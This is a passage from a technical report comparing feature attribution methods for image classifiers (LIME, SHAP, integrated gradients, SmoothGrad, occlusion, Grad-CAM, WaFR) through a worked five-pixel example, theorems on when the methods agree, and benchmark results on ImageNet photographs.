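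### Sharing a region's value equally

Like LIME's superpixel maps, a map from Partition SHAP or ShapBPT doesn't show differences within a final region. Suppose a region of 1,024 pixels has a value of 0.3, all of it due to an eye that covers 50 pixels. The map spreads the value evenly, so each pixel gets about 0.0003, including the 974 that contributed nothing. If the value were divided among the eye's pixels alone, each would get 0.006, about 20 times as much.

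The equal split can violate the dummy condition for single pixels and hide evidence against the class. If one part of a region contributes 0.5 and another −0.2, every pixel in the region gets a positive score.

The adaptive search can also make equally important features look unequal. Suppose a photograph contains two equally important eyes, and the software isolates one before the budget runs out but leaves the other in a large region. The first appears as a bright spot and the second as a faint patch, although both regions have the same total score. Displaying the borders of the final regions, or running the method again with a larger budget, would help a user recognise such cases.

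### One image, several sets of Shapley values

Even exact Shapley values depend on the payoff, and in particular on what replaces the hidden pixels. Take a classifier whose output is simply the value of one pixel, 0 for black or 1 for white. A second pixel beside it always has the same colour in the training images, half of which are white at that spot and half black, but the classifier ignores it. For an image in which both pixels are white, four payoffs give these Shapley values:

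| What replaces hidden pixels | First pixel | Second pixel | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| White | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Values from random training images | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Values from training images that match the visible pixels | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.5 |

All four satisfy Shapley's conditions. In the last row, the second pixel gets half the credit because seeing it reveals the colour of the first. It isn't a dummy player in that game, even though the classifier never uses it.

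Lundberg and Lee define SHAP values using the payoff in the last row, a conditional expectation. It is hard to compute for images, so Kernel SHAP usually treats the pixels as independent and takes replacement values from a background set or a single reference. Sarpong and Commey describe a long dispute over whether conditional or independent replacements are right. Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum recommend independent replacements for almost all purposes, because the conditional payoff confuses association with causation. Aas, Jullum and Løland object that independent replacements test the model on combinations of values that never occur in real data.

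Independent replacements seem better for finding faults in a classifier, because a pixel that the network ignores always gets zero. A conditional payoff could give credit to a dog's collar that the network ignores, just because a collar makes a dog likely. Independent replacements can still produce unrealistic images, and this problem is more serious for photographs than for most tables because neighbouring pixels are closely related.

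According to the documentation, the image version of SHAP can fill hidden pixels with a fixed value, a blur or inpainting. A fixed grey gives a single-reference payoff, while inpainting gives one closer to the conditional payoff, because the visible pixels determine the fill. The method's name stays the same whichever fill is used, so two maps labelled "Partition SHAP" can divide different totals among the same regions of the same photograph.

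## When the methods agree, with a worked example

A function small enough to work out by hand shows exactly where the methods part ways. Take an image of five pixels, with 0 for black and 1 for white, and a classifier whose class score is

f = 2x_1 + 12x_2²x_3x_4 + 3x_5

In the image, the first four pixels are white and the fifth is black, so the class score is 14. The reference image is all black and scores 0, so the difference to explain is 14. Pixel 1 adds 2 on its own. Pixels 2, 3 and 4 together add 12, but they add nothing if any of them is black. Pixel 5 would raise the score if it were brighter, but it is black in both images.

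### Six answers for five pixels

| Method | Pixel 1 | Pixel 2 | Pixel 3 | Pixel 4 | Pixel 5 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 2 | 24 | 12 | 12 | 3 | 53 |
| Gradient times input | 2 | 24 | 12 | 12 | 0 | 50 |
| Occlusion, one pixel at a time | 2 | 12 | 12 | 12 | 0 | 38 |
| Integrated gradients | 2 | 6 | 3 | 3 | 0 | 14 |
| Shapley values | 2 | 4 | 4 | 4 | 0 | 14 |
| LIME, very wide kernel, one pixel per region | 2 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 0 | 11 |

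All six methods give pixel 1 a score of 2, because its effect is the same whatever the other pixels are. They differ on the three pixels that act together, and only the gradient gives pixel 5 a score.

The gradient for pixel 2 is 24x_2x_3x_4, which is 24 at this image. Pixels 3 and 4 get 12 because they aren't squared. Pixel 5 gets 3 because brightening it would raise the class score, even though it contributes nothing now. Multiplying by the input removes that 3 and leaves the other attributions unchanged, since the other pixels all have the value 1. The attributions then total 50, which is far too high because the class score climbs much more steeply near this image than near black.

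Occlusion gives 12 to each of pixels 2, 3 and 4, because blackening any one of them removes the whole joint effect. This counts the same 12 three times, so the total exceeds 14 by 24.

All four white pixels have brightness α at position α on the integrated gradients path. The gradient for pixel 2 is then 24α³, which averages 24/4 = 6 along the path. The gradient for each of pixels 3 and 4 is 12α³, which averages 3.

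The square does not affect the Shapley values, because they use only images in which each pixel is fully black or fully white, and 0² = 0 and 1² = 1. Pixels 2, 3 and 4 are therefore interchangeable, and each gets a third of 12, which is 4.

Under the wide-kernel formula, a pixel's LIME score is twice the difference between the average output over copies that show the pixel and the average over all copies. Over all copies, pixel 1 adds 1 on average. The three joint pixels are all visible in an eighth of the copies, so they add 1.5 on average, and the average output is 2.5. Among the copies that show pixel 2, all three are visible in a quarter, so the average output is 1 + 3 = 4. Pixel 2's score is therefore 2 × (4 − 2.5) = 3. RISE would score each pixel by the average output over the copies that show it, which gives 3.5, 4, 4, 4 and 2.5.

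LIME's scores add up to 11 instead of 14 because its linear model fits poorly. *Explaining by Removing* gives a formula for the model's constant, which here is 2.5 − 11/2 = −3. The model therefore predicts −3 for the black image and 8 for the original, where the true outputs are 0 and 14. Kernel SHAP has to match both true outputs exactly, so its scores add up to 14.

With five regions, LIME's default kernel gives yet another set of scores, about 2.15, 4.87, 4.87, 4.87 and 0.15 if we ignore the ridge penalty, which add up to 16.9. A still narrower kernel would push the three joint scores towards occlusion's 12, the limit that *On the Robustness of Removal-Based Feature Attributions* identifies. Pixel 5 scores 0.15 even though it is already black and hiding it behind black changes nothing. A copy's weight depends on how many pixels are visible, which makes the pixels' on-off states slightly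 correlated in the weighted sample. Because of this correlation, part of the joint effect that a linear model can't fit is assigned to pixels 1 and 5.

### Dividing a joint effect

In *Understanding and Unifying Fourteen Attribution Methods with Taylor Interactions*, Deng, Zou and colleagues (2023) give a general account of these differences. They expand the model's output around the reference image into a sum of terms. A term with one pixel, such as 2x_1, is an independent effect, and a term with several, such as 12x_2²x_3x_4, is an interaction effect. They prove that fourteen methods can be written as weighted sums of these effects, so the methods differ in their weights.

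Shapley values split the joint term equally, so each pixel gets a weight of one third. Integrated gradients weight each pixel by its exponent divided by the sum of the exponents, which gives 2/4, 1/4 and 1/4. Occlusion gives every pixel a weight of 1. Gradient times input uses the exponents themselves, 2, 1 and 1, because differentiating a power multiplies it by its exponent.

Deng and colleagues propose three principles for dividing credit fairly. An independent effect should go entirely to its own pixel, an interaction effect should go only to the pixels involved, and the shares of an interaction should add up to the whole. Integrated gradients, Shapley values and the Rescale rule of DeepLIFT satisfy all three. Occlusion violates the third. When it removes a patch instead of a single pixel, it can also violate the second, because every pixel in the patch gets credit for interactions that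 involve only some of them. Wide-kernel LIME also violates the third principle, because it assigns only 9 of the 12 points.

These principles don't determine whether pixel 2 should get 4 or 6, since both answers satisfy them. As with min(x_1, x_2) earlier, equal shares suit someone who wants to know which pixels must be present, while someone who wants to know how the score changes as the whole picture fades has reason to give pixel 2 more.

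The theory has been harder to test than to prove because the expansion doesn't strictly apply to ReLU networks, whose slopes change abruptly. Deng and colleagues tested seven of their formulas on polynomials and on small sigmoid networks trained on handwritten digits. Using only first- and second-order terms, the formulas predicted the sigmoid networks' actual scores with average errors below 3%. But the reference images were noisy copies of the original. A black reference image would be farther from the original, so the expansion would probably need many more terms.

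### When integrated gradients equal Shapley values

Replacing x_2² with x_2 removes the disagreement between the two complete methods. The gradient for each of pixels 2, 3 and 4 becomes 12α², which averages 4. *Model free variable importance for high dimensional data* (Hama, Mase and Owen, 2022) proves a more general result. With inputs rescaled so that the reference is 0 everywhere and the image is 1 everywhere, integrated gradients equal the Shapley values if the function is a product of the same one-pixel function h for each pixel involved. The same is true for any sum of such products, even if h differs from one product to the next.

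With p pixels in the product, each Shapley value is (h(1)^p − h(0)^p)/p, because the pixels are interchangeable and their values must sum to h(1)^p − h(0)^p. Each integrated gradient is the integral of h′h^(p−1), which has the same value. The methods disagree when only pixel 2 is squared, and squaring all three pixels would restore the agreement.

Terms with a single pixel can have any smooth shape. The condition on interactions between pixels is much stricter, and Hama and colleagues call the functions that meet it "quite special". Ordinary training doesn't force a network to meet it, so the theorem is no reason to expect the methods to give equal attributions on photographs.

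The Aumann-Shapley method, which extends Shapley values to infinitely many players, offers a way to turn one attribution method into the other. Economists use it to share costs among customers who can each demand any amount of a service. In *The Many Shapley Values for Model Explanation*, Sundararajan and Najmi (2019) cut each pixel's change into m equal steps and treat each step as a player. As m grows, adding these players in random order follows the straight path from black to the image more closely.

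In the example, pixel 2's steps receive 6 − 2/m in total, and those of pixels 3 and 4 receive 3 + 1/m each:

| Steps per pixel | Pixel 2 | Pixel 3 | Pixel 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (ordinary Shapley values) | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| 2 | 5 | 3.5 | 3.5 |
| 10 | 5.8 | 3.1 | 3.1 |
| No limit (integrated gradients) | 6 | 3 | 3 |

The square matters only because pixels can be half-lit. When pixel 2 is lit in two steps, it supplies only a quarter of its final factor at the halfway point, so it has more left to add later, when its neighbours are likely to be lit.

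### What singles out each method

Completeness, linearity, symmetry and a score of zero for unused inputs single out the Shapley value only when each player is either present or absent. Sundararajan and Najmi point out that infinitely many methods satisfy all four when inputs have a continuous range, so choosing among them takes further conditions. Shapley values with a fixed reference and integrated gradients are both unaffected by a change of units, such as measuring brightness from 0 to 255 instead of 0 to 1, but they differ on one further property.

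Shapley values satisfy demand monotonicity, which means that if brightening a pixel can never lower the model's output, brightening it must never lower its score. Integrated gradients satisfy proportionality, which means that if the output depends only on the sum of the inputs and the reference is zero, scores must be proportional to the input values. For example, (x_1 + x_2)³ at (5, 1) has an output of 216. Integrated gradients give scores of 180 and 36, in the ratio 5 to 1, while Shapley values give 170 and 46. Sundararajan and Najmi find the integrated gradients scores "a bit more principled", which is reasonable for a function of a sum, but few image classifiers have that form.

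*Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method* (2023) notes that two later papers found counterexamples to the original claim that integrated gradients are unique, as well as problems in its proofs. Lundberg and Lee's claim that only Shapley values satisfy completeness and consistency is wrong as stated, because it omits symmetry. Sundararajan and Najmi refute it with a method that always reveals the inputs in one fixed order and scores each by what it adds. Applied to the five pixels from left to right, that method gives 2, 0, 0, 12 and 0. These scores satisfy completeness and consistency, but pixel 4 gets all the credit for a joint effect because it is the last of the pixels involved to be revealed.

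The same paper shows that DeepSHAP can violate symmetry, which Shapley values satisfy. DeepSHAP works through the network one operation at a time, so its scores depend on how the network arranges the multiplication, even when the function is the same. If the network first multiplies x_3 by x_4 and then multiplies the result by x_2², each factor of the last product gets 6, so x_2, x_3 and x_4 get 6, 3 and 3. If it first multiplies x_2² by x_3, they get 3, 3 and 6.

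### Grouping the pixels

If pixels 2, 3 and 4 are grouped into one region, as in a superpixel, the class score becomes the sum of 2 when pixel 1 is visible and 12 when the region is visible, with no interaction between them. The region's Shapley value is 12. LIME also gives it 12, whatever the kernel width, because a linear model now fits the score of every copy exactly. Occluding the region lowers the class score by 12, and the integrated gradients inside it add up to 6 + 3 + 3 = 12. Only gradient times input still gives a different value, 48.

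Whether the methods agree depends on how the pixels are grouped into regions. Suppose one region contains pixels 2 and 3, and another contains only pixel 4. Shapley values and wide-kernel LIME assign 6 to each region, integrated gradients assigns 9 and 3, and occlusion assigns 12 and 12. SHAP's region scores and integrated gradients summed over the same regions can therefore match for one segmentation of a photograph and differ for another.

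Regions that keep interacting pixels together make the methods agree, at the usual cost of hiding which pixels inside them matter.

### Linear models

With no interactions at all, the boundaries stop mattering. Garreau and Mardaoui prove that for a linear model, LIME's score for a region J is

β_J = Σ_(i in J) w_i (x_i − fill_i)

where w_i is the weight of pixel i. Integrated gradients and Shapley values give the same number when their scores are added up over the region, and so does occluding it. The kernel width drops out, because hiding a region changes the output by the same amount in every copy. Garreau and Mardaoui checked this on a handwritten digit, using a linear model with larger weights towards the lower right. One superpixel there contained only black pixels, and with a black fill LIME gave it zero in spite of the large weights.

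For the methods to agree, they must also use the same fill. In the four-pixel dog classifier, suppose the first two pixels form one region and the last two form another. With a black fill, every method gives the regions scores of 384.3 and 50.4. LIME's default fill is each region's mean value, here 143.5 and 13, which changes the scores to −17.5 and 23.1. The first region, which had the higher score with a black fill, now counts slightly against "dog". Integrated gradients would give the same two scores if its reference image were the picture with each region replaced by its mean. Differences between default LIME and integrated gradients from black can therefore come from the fill as much as from the method.

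### LIME against integrated gradients on trained networks

A deep network isn't linear, but it may be close enough to linear between the image and its fill for the formula to hold roughly. Garreau and Mardaoui tested this on 1,000 small pictures from the ten-class CIFAR-10 collection and 1,000 photographs from a 2017 recognition contest built on ImageNet. They computed integrated gradients in 20 steps, with the mean-colour image as the reference, and summed them over each of LIME's superpixels. Then they compared each method's five top-ranked superpixels, dividing the number in both lists by the number in at least one.

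| Network | Layers | Overlap of the top five | Regions in common, roughly |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, simplest network | 1 | 0.99 | 5 |
| CIFAR-10, small convolutional | 4 | 0.81 | 4.5 |
| CIFAR-10, medium convolutional | 8 | 0.75 | 4.3 |
| CIFAR-10, larger convolutional | 12 | 0.71 | 4.2 |
| ImageNet, MobileNetV2 | 88 | 0.43 | 3.0 |
| ImageNet, DenseNet121 | 121 | 0.42 | 3.0 |
| ImageNet, InceptionV3 | 159 | 0.35 | 2.6 |

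Two random sets of five regions out of 60 would overlap by about 0.05. So even for InceptionV3, the two methods share about half of their top regions, compared with less than one in ten by chance. The regions that differed were often close together.

The overlap falls as the networks get deeper, but the ImageNet photographs are also much larger and have more varied content than the other images. LIME's random sampling adds further disagreement. The near-perfect match in the top row comes from a network that was right only 35% of the time. Garreau and Mardaoui add that the scores were quite different even when the rankings overlapped.

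On smooth networks, summed integrated gradients give a first look at what LIME would highlight, using 20 gradient computations instead of 1,000 forward passes. This fails completely for a model such as a random forest, whose output changes in jumps. Its gradient is zero almost everywhere, so every integrated gradient is zero too, while LIME still works.

### SmoothGrad and a continuous LIME

A different version of LIME, called C-LIME, gives the same scores as SmoothGrad when both use the same noise and enough samples. *Towards the Unification and Robustness of Perturbation and Gradient Based Explanations* (Agarwal, Jabbari and colleagues, 2021) defines C-LIME, which adds normally distributed noise to every input instead of switching regions off. It then weights all the noisy copies equally and fits an ordinary linear regression with no penalty.

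To see why, let a be a noisy copy of the image, with independent noise of standard deviation σ on each input. The regression coefficient of input i is then its covariance with the output divided by its variance:

β_i = cov(a_i, f(a)) / σ²

This covariance equals σ² times the average of ∂f/∂a_i by Stein's lemma, a standard result about the normal distribution. The σ² cancels, leaving the average gradient over noisy copies, which is SmoothGrad.

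In the five-pixel example with σ = 0.2, both methods give 2, 24, 12.48, 12.48 and 3. The two middle scores rise from 12 to 12.48 because the average of x_2² over the noise is 1 + σ². Ordinary wide-kernel LIME gave 2, 3, 3, 3 and 0. C-LIME thus behaves like a gradient, even in giving the black pixel a score of 3. The equivalence doesn't carry over to the superpixel maps that most people know as LIME.

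The two also need different numbers of samples. In the bounds that Agarwal and colleagues derive, the number of samples grows with the logarithm of the number of inputs for SmoothGrad, and slightly faster than the number of inputs for C-LIME. Like LIME on single pixels, C-LIME needs more copies than there are inputs, while each backward pass of SmoothGrad covers all the inputs at once. They also found that SmoothGrad settled faster in experiments on artificial data and on tables from online shopping and finance.

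Because the two methods are equivalent, a proof about one applies to both. If the gradient's length never exceeds G, the maps of two images differ by at most G/(2σ) times the distance between the images. Raising the noise level σ therefore makes the maps more stable, but they then describe a more smoothed version of the model.

### Different neighbourhoods

*Which Explanation Should I Choose?* (Han, Srinivas and Lakkaraju, 2022) extends this idea to eight methods. Each method fits a linear function to the model, but they differ in which altered images they use and what the linear function has to match.

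| Altered images | Match the output | Match the gradient |
|---|---|---|
| Noisy copies | C-LIME | SmoothGrad; plain gradient as the noise shrinks to nothing |
| Copies with parts hidden | LIME, Kernel SHAP, occlusion | |
| Evenly dimmed copies | | Integrated gradients; gradient times input if the dimming is slight |

DeepLIFT, Grad-CAM, DeconvNet and guided backpropagation don't fit the scheme.

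Han and colleagues also prove what they call a no free lunch theorem. If the model isn't linear, an explanation that fits it well on one set of altered images must fit badly on some other set. In the five-pixel example, darkening pixel 2 from 1 to 0.9 lowers the class score by 2.28. The gradient predicts a drop of 2.4, which is close, while a tenth of the pixel's Shapley value is only 0.4. Blackening the pixel lowers the score by 12, which occlusion gives exactly, while the gradient predicts 24. The best map therefore depends on which changes to the image someone has decided matter.

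### Properties by method

The methods compare as follows on the five properties from the start of the report. The entries for LIME and SmoothGrad assume unlimited samples, and those for removal methods assume one pixel per region and a fixed fill.

| Method | Complete | Linear | Zero for an unused input | Equal scores for symmetric inputs | Same scores for equal functions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
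| Plain gradient, signed SmoothGrad | No | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Gradient times input | No | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Occlusion | No | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| LIME | No | Yes | Only with a very wide kernel | Yes | Yes |
| Shapley values | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Integrated gradients | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| DeepLIFT, DeepSHAP | Yes | Depends on the network | No | No | No |

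DeepLIFT gets a "no" for unused inputs because of the two networks f and g described earlier, which always have the same output but get different scores. A network that computes f − g always returns zero, so neither input affects it, but DeepLIFT would still give the inputs scores of −0.5 and 0.5.

For integrated gradients, completeness requires the class score to have a gradient at almost every point of the path. The function max(x_1, x_2) has no gradient where its inputs are equal, and they are equal along the whole path from (0, 0) to (1, 1). This is unlikely to happen with a photograph.

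The two properties that distinguish Shapley values and integrated gradients don't help with some common questions, even though these methods look clearly best in the table.

### Same score, opposite behaviour

Consider a classifier that depends on one pixel, whose value in the image is 0.5. The reference is black. Here are three versions of the classifier:

| Version | Output for values from 0 to 0.4 | Output for values from 0.4 to 0.6 | Effect of brightening the pixel by 0.1 |
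|---|---|---|---|
| Rising | x | x | +0.1 |
| Falling | 1.5x | 1 − x | −0.1 |
| Flat | 1.25x | 0.5 | 0 |

All three versions output 0.5 for the image and 0 for black, so any complete method must give the pixel a score of 0.5 in each. A user who sees only that score can't tell whether brightening the pixel would raise the output, lower it or leave it unchanged.

Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, turn this into a general theorem. A user wants to decide between two hypotheses about how the model responds when one input varies within a set interval around its present value, for example "rising" and "flat". The user may apply any rule, but only to the scores. If the scores come from a method that is complete and linear, then

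specificity ≤ 1 − sensitivity

Sensitivity here is the guaranteed chance of recognising "flat" when it is true, and specificity is the same for "rising". Guessing by coin toss gives 0.5 for each, which already reaches the limit.

The theorem has two conditions. The reference must sometimes take values outside the interval, as a black reference does for any pixel that isn't nearly black. The set of possible models must also include functions that behave in the chosen way inside the interval and follow straight lines outside it, which neural networks with ReLUs can represent. The theorem doesn't apply if the user already knows the model is linear, since every method in the first table then identifies the behaviour correctly.

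The proof builds two models, one for each hypothesis. Inside the interval, each model matches its hypothesis. Outside the interval, each is a straight line whose slope we can choose. Changing the slope changes the output at the reference but not the behaviour near the image. By completeness, the pixel's score is the output at the image minus the output at the reference, so we can get any score by choosing the slope. Linearity extends this to images with many pixels because, when a model is a sum of one-pixel functions, each pixel's score depends only on its own function. Both models can therefore have the same score, so no rule based on scores can tell them apart.

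Conversely, suppose the "rising" classifier starts at 2 for black and falls to 0.4 before it begins to rise. Its behaviour near the image is unchanged, but the pixel's score goes from 0.5 to −1.5. So a negative score doesn't mean that brightening the pixel would lower the output.

### Gradients and LIME under the same test

The plain gradient isn't complete, so the theorem doesn't cover it. In the three classifiers above, the gradient is 1, −1 and 0, which gives the right answer each time. Bilodeau and colleagues prove that the gradient always distinguishes a sensitive input from an insensitive one when the changes are small enough. This guarantee doesn't extend to larger changes.

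LIME isn't complete either, but it has the same problem here. When the output depends on a single region, LIME's score is the output with that region shown minus the output with it hidden. With a black fill, both LIME and occlusion would give 0.5 to all three classifiers. The problem comes from comparing the image with something far from it. Completeness commits a method to that comparison, but methods that aren't complete can make it too.

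A worst-case theorem doesn't establish how often the worst case occurs in trained networks. Bilodeau and colleagues first studied a family of very simple functions, ax^n − x with a drawn at random. They proved that, under mild conditions on the reference, complete and linear methods get the direction of the local effect wrong at least a quarter of the time. They then trained ten networks on each of eight datasets, three of which contained images (handwritten digits, clothing and CIFAR-10). For 20 examples per network, they varied single inputs by up to 10% of their range and recorded the output. Their questions included whether raising the input would raise the output and whether the output was unusually sensitive to that input.

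SHAP and integrated gradients performed close to random guessing on almost every dataset. On tabular data, the gradient, SmoothGrad and LIME sometimes did much better. On images, all five methods performed at about the level of random guessing.

The image result is good evidence against reading a single pixel's score as advice about changing that pixel, but much weaker evidence about whether a region map shows the object that the network relied on. The version of LIME in these experiments added noise to single inputs, as C-LIME does, rather than using superpixels. SHAP hid groups of pixels, but the experiments tested its scores on individual pixels. The test also covered only ten sampled pixels per image, most of which probably have little effect on their own.

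*The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) proves that no feature ranking can be faithful, stable and complete at once when the features are strongly correlated, as neighbouring pixels are. The proof rests on the Rashomon property, which roughly means that equally good models can rely on different features.

### Asking the model directly

Bilodeau and colleagues recommend stating the question precisely and then testing it directly on the model. Suppose a hospital wants to know whether its X-ray classifier reacts to a watermark. An engineer can test this without an attribution map by randomly changing the watermark's pixels, running the classifier on each altered X-ray and checking whether the output changes.

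They work out how many runs this takes. Assume that the output never changes by more than L per unit of change in the input, and that the engineer wants to detect an effect of at least ε somewhere within a range δ. For one pixel, n random tests never raise a false alarm, and they find a real effect with probability

1 − (1 − 2ε/(Lδ))^n

With L = 1, an effect of 0.01 and a range of 0.05, five runs are enough for a 92% chance. The number of runs needed rises exponentially with the number of pixels that vary independently. A watermark of ten pixels takes roughly 20,000 runs, 20 times LIME's default.

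If the engineer only wants to know whether erasing the watermark would change the diagnosis, far less work is needed. The engineer can edit one X-ray and rerun the classifier to find out for that patient, and repeating this on a few hundred X-rays would show how often the diagnosis changes. The engineer still has to choose what to paint over the watermark, but the result no longer depends on how a method divides credit among the pixels.

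## How the maps compare in tests

Most tests of attribution maps are indirect, because nobody knows exactly which pixels a network relied on in an ordinary photograph. They measure, for example, whether removing the top-ranked pixels lowers the network's output or whether the scores fall on the labelled object.

### Deletion and insertion

Deletion removes pixels from most to least relevant and records the probability of the class after each step. The score is the area under the curve of those probabilities, so lower is better. Insertion starts from a blurred picture and restores the pixels in the same order, so a higher score is better. On images of 224 by 224 pixels, Danese and colleagues remove or restore 1% of the pixels at a time, about 502 pixels per step.

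Deletion tests only how a map ranks the pixels, so it can't show whether the scores have the right size. In the five-pixel classifier from the previous section, deleting pixels in order of Shapley value removes 2, 3, 4, 1 and then 5, and the class score goes from 14 to 2, 2, 2, 0 and 0. The area under this curve is 2.6 if the whole image has a width of 1. Integrated gradients, occlusion, LIME and gradient times input can all produce the same order, so they also get 2.6, although their pixel scores add up to totals from 11 to 50. The plain gradient ranks pixel 5 above pixel 1 and gets 3.0.

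Like occlusion, deletion can mislead when evidence is redundant. Zhou, Booth and colleagues (2021), in *Do Feature Attribution Methods Correctly Attribute Features?*, point out that if either of two inputs is enough for the prediction, whichever is removed first appears useless. They also criticise a slower test that removes the top-ranked pixels from the training images, trains a new network and checks how far its accuracy falls. The new network may reach the same accuracy using other pixels, and that result would not show which pixels the original network used.

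The deletion and insertion tests resemble what the removal methods compute. Occlusion gives its highest score to the patch whose removal lowers the output most, and a map does well in the first steps of deletion if it ranks such patches first. Shapley values average the effect of revealing each region over many orders, and insertion follows one such order. Gradient methods never run the network on a partly hidden picture, so these tests favour the removal methods. The values used to fill hidden pixels affect both the test results and the removal methods' scores.

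### Correlation and location

Another test, μFidelity, resembles the correlation test that Murphy and Shrestha used for path methods. It removes random groups of patches and checks whether groups with higher scores lower the output more. A perfect ranking gets 1 and a random map gets about 0. LIME and Kernel SHAP have an advantage again, because both fit their scores to outputs for partly hidden images.

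Localisation tests compare the map with an outline of the object. The Pointing Game counts how often the highest-scoring pixel lies inside the outline, and a related test measures what share of the positive relevance lies inside a box around the object. Both assume that the network used the object to classify the image. If a network identified wolves by the snow around them, a correct map would mark the snow and fail the test. Danese et al. and Rashid et al. both acknowledge this problem.

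The photographs also affect the scores, because people tend to put the subject in the middle. Danese and colleagues included a "centre map", a blob in the middle of the picture that doesn't depend on the photograph or the network. On 247 ImageNet photographs, its highest point fell on the object 69% of the time, so a score of 75% on this test is very weak evidence that a method works.

Image grids avoid the bias towards the centre. Four photographs of different classes form a 2 by 2 grid, and the test measures how much of the positive relevance for each class falls in its own cell. A map that does not depend on the class scores 0.25 on average. Danese and colleagues used only photographs that the network classified with at least 99% confidence. Relevance on either the animal or its background counts, since the network may use either. However, the grids are unusual inputs, because few training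 images contain four separate photographs.

### Thirteen methods on 1,000 photographs

In November 2026, Danese and colleagues compared WaFR, which uses the low-pass fill described earlier, with 12 other model-agnostic methods. On a 224 by 224 image, WaFR hides random combinations of 256 patches in 1,023 copies and fits a linear model to the outputs, as LIME does. Its penalty favours explanations made of a few patches or a few broad patterns.

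On larger images, WaFR first searches for the evidence. It covers 16 squares one at a time and splits a square into quarters if covering it changes the class score by more than a quarter of the largest change at that level. It stops at squares 8 pixels wide or less. An image 8,192 pixels wide takes eight rounds of splitting. If the search splits one square in each round, it needs 17 + 4 × 8 = 49 forward passes, and 127 random masks for the rest of the image bring the total to 176.

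These are some of the results for 1,000 ImageNet photographs, one from each class:

| Method | Forward passes | Deletion, ResNet-50 | Deletion, VGG16 | Insertion, ResNet-50 | Insertion, VGG16 | μFidelity, ResNet-50 | μFidelity, VGG16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random map | 0 | 0.152 | 0.090 | 0.352 | 0.239 | −0.050 | −0.043 |
| Centre map | 0 | 0.194 | 0.169 | 0.576 | 0.507 | 0.184 | 0.172 |
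| Occlusion | 50 | 0.192 | 0.107 | 0.655 | 0.615 | 0.310 | 0.440 |
| RISE | 8,000 or 4,000 | 0.130 | 0.115 | 0.736 | 0.675 | 0.382 | 0.386 |
| LIME | 1,000 | 0.134 | 0.111 | 0.718 | 0.635 | 0.391 | 0.388 |
| Kernel SHAP | 1,002 | 0.142 | 0.117 | 0.645 | 0.557 | 0.397 | 0.386 |
| Partition SHAP | 5,000 | 0.066 | 0.051 | 0.734 | 0.659 | 0.494 | 0.533 |
| ShapBPT | 1,000 | 0.125 | 0.096 | 0.714 | 0.640 | 0.435 | 0.457 |
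| WaFR | 1,024 | 0.069 | 0.049 | 0.717 | 0.640 | 0.537 | 0.570 |

Partition SHAP and WaFR score far better than the other methods on deletion. But Partition SHAP used about five times as many passes as LIME, Kernel SHAP or WaFR, so its lead over LIME may be partly due to the extra passes.

LIME and Kernel SHAP can be compared more fairly, because both scored 50 superpixels from the SLIC algorithm with almost the same number of passes. Their results are nearly the same on deletion and μFidelity, and LIME does better on insertion. The two SHAP methods have very different results from each other. In this comparison, the regions and the number of passes seem to matter more than whether a method uses LIME's weights or Shapley's.

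The random map does well enough on deletion to cast doubt on the test. It beats occlusion on both networks, and on VGG16 it beats every method in the table except Partition SHAP and WaFR. Removing random pixels leaves specks all over the picture, which probably disrupts a network's prediction faster than removing one compact patch. Danese and colleagues note that deletion scores can depend on the shape of the removed area instead of its content, so they also used ROAD, a version that fills each gap with slightly noisy values estimated from neighbouring pixels. On ResNet-50, WaFR scored 0.139, Partition SHAP 0.148 and occlusion 0.266, where lower is better. On VGG16, WaFR and Partition SHAP were too close to separate.

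### Gradient methods on the same images

Danese and colleagues ran the gradient methods separately because these need access to the network. For insertion on ResNet-50, the plain gradient scored 0.467, SmoothGrad 0.626 and Grad-CAM 0.685. The plain gradient did worse than the centre map, and Grad-CAM, which takes a single forward and backward pass, did better than Kernel SHAP. Grad-CAM++, a variant that weights the gradients differently, scored 0.672 for insertion, 0.156 for deletion and 0.360 for μFidelity.

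Grad-CAM did much worse on a vision transformer, ViT-B/16, where its μFidelity was 0.042, below the centre map's 0.112. SmoothGrad scored 0.126, Kernel SHAP 0.213 and WaFR 0.343. Danese and colleagues took Grad-CAM's values from the last transformer block, and using another layer might have given a higher score.

The grid test covers both groups of methods:

| Method | Share in the right cell, ResNet-50 | Share in the right cell, VGG16 |
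|---|---|---|
| Random map, centre map | 0.250 | 0.250 |
| RISE | 0.277 | 0.284 |
| Grad-CAM++ | 0.427 | 0.392 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.429 | 0.395 |
| Plain gradient | 0.451 | 0.434 |
| SmoothGrad | 0.548 | 0.417 |
| Occlusion | 0.617 | 0.695 |
| LIME | 0.662 | 0.592 |
| Partition SHAP | 0.694 | 0.802 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.816 | 0.769 |
| ShapBPT | 0.860 | 0.825 |
| Kernel SHAP | 0.872 | 0.817 |
| WaFR | 0.915 | 0.896 |

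The test used 500 grids per network, but only 100 of them for RISE, LIME and Partition SHAP. Kernel SHAP, unremarkable in the first table, is close to the top here, and Grad-CAM nearly matches it with a tiny fraction of the computation. Methods that score single pixels do poorly because noise spread over the whole grid pulls their share towards 0.25.

RISE has the best insertion score on both networks but almost the worst grid score. Its grid score is low because RISE gives an irrelevant patch the average prediction instead of zero, so every cell receives a lot of positive relevance even when the right cell ranks highest. On photographs of industrial defects from the VisA collection, only 2% of RISE's positive relevance fell in the box around the defect. When Danese and colleagues kept only the top 0.1% of pixels, the figure rose to 59%.

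WaFR benefits from the opposite choice, because on large images it gives positive scores only to the squares its search singled out. Danese and colleagues checked how much this helped by keeping the signed scores everywhere else. WaFR's share on the VisA photographs fell from 0.648 to 0.620, still well above Partition SHAP's 0.377, so the sign convention accounts for little of its lead there.

Two localisation tests can also give conflicting results for the same map. Danese and colleagues explained an object detector on 20 aerial images, some with several objects of the same class. The top-ranked pixel in the integrated gradients map fell on an object in 80% of the images, compared with 72% for WaFR. But across all the objects, integrated gradients ranked object pixels no better than chance. The detector's output was the highest score from any tile of the image, so the gradient was zero outside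 that tile and the map marked only one object.

### Slides of more than a billion pixels

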